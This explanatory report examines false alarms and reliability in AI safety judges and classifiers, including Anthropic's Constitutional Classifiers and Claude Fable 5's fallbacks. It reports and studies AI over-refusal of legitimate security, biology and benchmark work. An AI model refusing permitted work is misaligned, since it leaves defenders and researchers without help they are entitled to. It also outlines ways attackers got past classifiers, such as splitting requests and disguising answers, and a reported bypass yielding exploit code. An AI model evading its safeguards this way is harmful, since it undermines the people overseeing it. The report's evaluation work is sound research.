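Repeated sampling also magnifies a judge's false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If an attack collects 100 harmless responses to a prompt, there is a 63% chance that the judge will flag at least one and count the attack as a success.

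*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. The judges' accuracy often fell close to chance. The responses were harder to judge than average because the researchers included only those that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, but a search for harmful prompts would keep the same kind of responses. The researchers recommend counting an attack as successful only when several responses to the same request are flagged.

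Using several judges doesn't always solve the problem. The seven judges in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) disagreed so often that the researchers kept only responses that all seven called safe or at least five called harmful, which left out the contested cases. Judges can also agree and be wrong. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), each of the seven judges missed most of the unsafe responses to requests disguised in one particular way, so a vote would probably have passed many of them.

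A filter removes only the errors it can detect, so checking the filtered set again with the same judge will find almost nothing wrong. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to clean their training data and to score the trained models. If it misclassifies some kind of unsafe response as safe, responses of that kind can enter the training data as preferred answers and later count as safe in the test.

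*HaloGuard 1.0* has a milder version of this problem. Its developers reviewed 1,420 cases where their classifier disagreed with the labels in public tests. They concluded that 77% of the prompts the tests labeled harmful and the classifier labeled harmless were in fact harmless. But they judged this by their own policy, which had also shaped the training data, so some of these cases may be differences between policies rather than mistakes in the tests.

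A filter can also do harm by rejecting good examples. HaloGuard's developers used a language model to check that translations of harmful prompts kept their original meaning. In a trial with Amharic, an Ethiopian language, it rejected 29 of 30 accurate translations. If the developers had kept that filter, nearly all the remaining Amharic prompts would have been harmless, and the classifier could have learned to treat Amharic itself as a sign of safety.

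They turned the check off for Amharic and some other African languages, so translations that soften a harmful request may now get through. They found the original problem by reviewing the rejected translations by hand, and checking the accepted ones would not have revealed it.

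## False alarms in deployed safety classifiers

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still produce far more false alarms than correct alarms, because almost all the requests it screens in daily use are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of those. The number of false alarms then depends on what share of the 9,999,900 harmless requests it flags.

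| False-alarm rate | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about 38,000 | 95 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

In general,

share of flags that are correct = π·t / [ π·t + (1 − π)·f ]

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, t is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. When harmful requests are this rare, f largely determines the result. Catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 95 would add five correct flags, while lowering f from 0.38% to 0.05% removes 33,000 wrong ones.

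A low average false alarm rate can also hide a high rate on one topic. Suppose 1% of harmless requests are about biology. If a classifier flags 0.05% of all harmless requests, and every one it flags is about biology, then it flags 5% of harmless biology requests.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The 100 harmful requests are invented, but Anthropic reported the 0.38% and 0.05% rates for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, in which one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the model's answer as it appears, stopping the answer if it looks harmful.

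The training data start from written rules, as HaloGuard's do. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for both lists. The developers then translate and paraphrase these, add jailbreak styles, and use automated red-teaming to produce more attacks. They also include harmless requests that they collected from contractors instead of real users.

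Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early prototype that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. An improved version reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. It increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant, and the true increase could have been zero or twice as high.

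Attackers later found two general ways around this design. They could split a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request.

The final system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a harm score from the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already done most of it. If the score is high enough, the system passes the conversation to a separate classifier and combines the two scores. In a month of screening real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5.5% of it, and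 the full system flagged 0.05%. Out of 10 million requests, the second stage would therefore examine 550,000 and clear all but about 5,000. The paper puts the system's added computation at roughly 1%.

The probe's training addresses a problem specific to classifiers that read an answer as it appears. One high score anywhere stops the answer, so a long harmless answer has many chances to cause a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word matters less. They then weight the loss at each position t by

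wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions s in the conversation. This is the softmax from contrastive learning, applied within one conversation. If a harmless answer had three positions with scores of 3, 0 and −3, and τ were 1, their weights would be about 95%, 5% and 0.2%. Nearly all the training would go into correcting the one position likely to cause a false alarm.

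### Where the lower refusal rate came from

Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, but most of that drop did not come from the two-stage design. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design and compared it with three newer ones. A serious breach here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Real traffic refused | Serious breaches per million attempts | Relative computing cost |
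|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 8.8 | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The rebuilt version of the old design refused 0.073%, so about 93% of the fall happened before the design changed. Much of that earlier fall may come from the threshold, the score above which a classifier flags a conversation. The developers set it so that the rebuilt system refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Some of the rest may be measurement error, given how uncertain the original 0.38% was. The rules had also grown to cover more kinds of weapon, but that should have raised the refusal rate, if anything.

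The exchange classifier is the clearest evidence that changing the architecture helps. To make it, Cunningham and colleagues gave their standard input classifier the answer as well as the input, with no special training for the task. Refusals and breaches both fell by about half. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems guarded different Claude models and the exchange classifier's breach rate is based on only two breaches.

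Adding the probe greatly reduced computing, but refusals were slightly more frequent than with the two previous systems. The probe's security advantage is also uncertain, because testers found one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts, compared with the 1.7 expected at the previous system's rate.

A developer can choose almost any false-alarm rate by moving the threshold, so a low rate alone is not evidence of good training data. Better data should let a classifier catch more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Sharma and colleagues call rules for permitted content "essential for limiting over-refusals", but comparing the two generations does not isolate the effect of the examples. Using more than a quarter of the training set did not improve the probe. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues list examples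 aimed at the boundary between allowed and restricted content as future work, so the 0.05% rate does not measure what such examples can do.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately accepted more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, because it considered the model capable enough at hacking and biology to need much broader filters. When a classifier flags a request in these areas, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Approved organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of the filters removed.

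The reasoning behind a broad filter can be put as a rule. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, blocking it costs less on average than allowing it when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

where C_false is the cost of a false alarm and C_miss is the cost of missing a harmful request. If a miss is 1,000 times as costly, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. A more capable model raises the cost of a miss and so lowers the threshold. Fallbacks lower it too, because an answer from a weaker model costs the user less than a refusal.

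At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered "in less than 5% of sessions" on average. This figure includes correct flags as well as false alarms, and it counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, 4.9% of sessions with 100 requests would contain at least one flag, so the launch figure can't be compared directly with 0.05%. It is also an average over all users, so it doesn't show that most biology and chemistry requests triggered a fallback.

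On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the new classifier it trained before restoring access on July 1. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

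The benefit of those extra false alarms is questionable. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. The company described the reported behaviour as routine defensive work that fell within a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, which it blocks deliberately to make sure it stops more of the harmful ones.

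In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe permitted uses in detail, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. Users could ask about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

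Biology fallbacks fell by 85% overall, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. Anthropic said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It didn't publish the share of harmful requests that the filter caught before and after the change, so the drop could mean that the filter became more accurate or just less strict.

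Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model's cybersecurity filter let users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, where attackers more often search. The filter blocked defensive coding less often than Fable 5's had at launch, but more often than Opus 5's. Anthropic also tested the model without its separate classifiers. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests through the programming interface and 0.34% on the company's chat site, but these rates leave out the false alarms users would meet from the classifiers.

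In November, Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On November 30, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had chosen an early release with broad filters over a delay of weeks or months.

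### What the training examples were

These cases would be more useful if Anthropic had published more about the training examples it used. For the August update, the company says that it wrote new training data from the revised rules, but not how many examples it used, what share were harmless, or how closely those resembled harmful requests. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, it mentions harmful exchanges, imitations of jailbreaks, attacks from automated red-teaming and an emphasis on long agent tasks, but no harmless examples. It may well have used some, since the system follows the approach of the Constitutional Classifiers, whose training data included them.

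Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method to protect the system, and a list of near-boundary examples could help an attacker find gaps. But without those details, nobody outside the company can tell whether harmless look-alikes, clearer rules or a different threshold produced the 85% fall. To find out, researchers would need to train one version of the classifier on the old examples and another on the new ones, set both to catch the same share of harmful requests, and compare their false alarms.

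### Who bears the cost

False alarms mainly affect people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task after harmless requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

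The most detailed evidence concerns computer security. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They tested three models from 2024 and counted 12.2% of the responses as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These refusals came from the chat models themselves rather than from separate classifiers like Fable's, but refusals from either would hinder the same people.

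| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |

Single words do not fully explain refusals. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from a list of attack terms and claims of authorisation, but this ranked a refused request above an answered one 57% of the time, little better than guessing. A representation of the whole request's meaning did so 83% of the time. This fits Xue and colleagues' finding that refusal spreads through the events and things a request mentions, even when the wording changes.

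The refusal rates in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases, including "potentially harmful" and "could be used for", which can easily appear in a helpful answer about malicious software. In a sample of 200 responses, the search counted 50% as refusals and human readers counted 35%. The overall rate was 12.2%, so the sample can't have been typical and doesn't provide a reliable correction. The paper describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but its count also includes evasive and uselessly vague answers.

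Telling the model about their role didn't help users avoid refusals. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as being on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Removing these claims lowered the refusal rate for those requests to 13.7%. However, the researchers appear to have rewritten and retried only the refused requests. Some of the fall may therefore be luck, because a retry could turn a refusal into an answer, and no answered requests were retried to offset this.

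A model has some reason to distrust a user's claim to be authorised, because an attacker can type the same words. Campbell and colleagues recommend treating authorisation as a separate signal instead of text in the prompt. Anthropic's verification programmes do something similar by checking security and life-science professionals before giving them models with looser filters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many cybersecurity and biology requests from Fable 5.2 users outside those programmes still go to less capable models.
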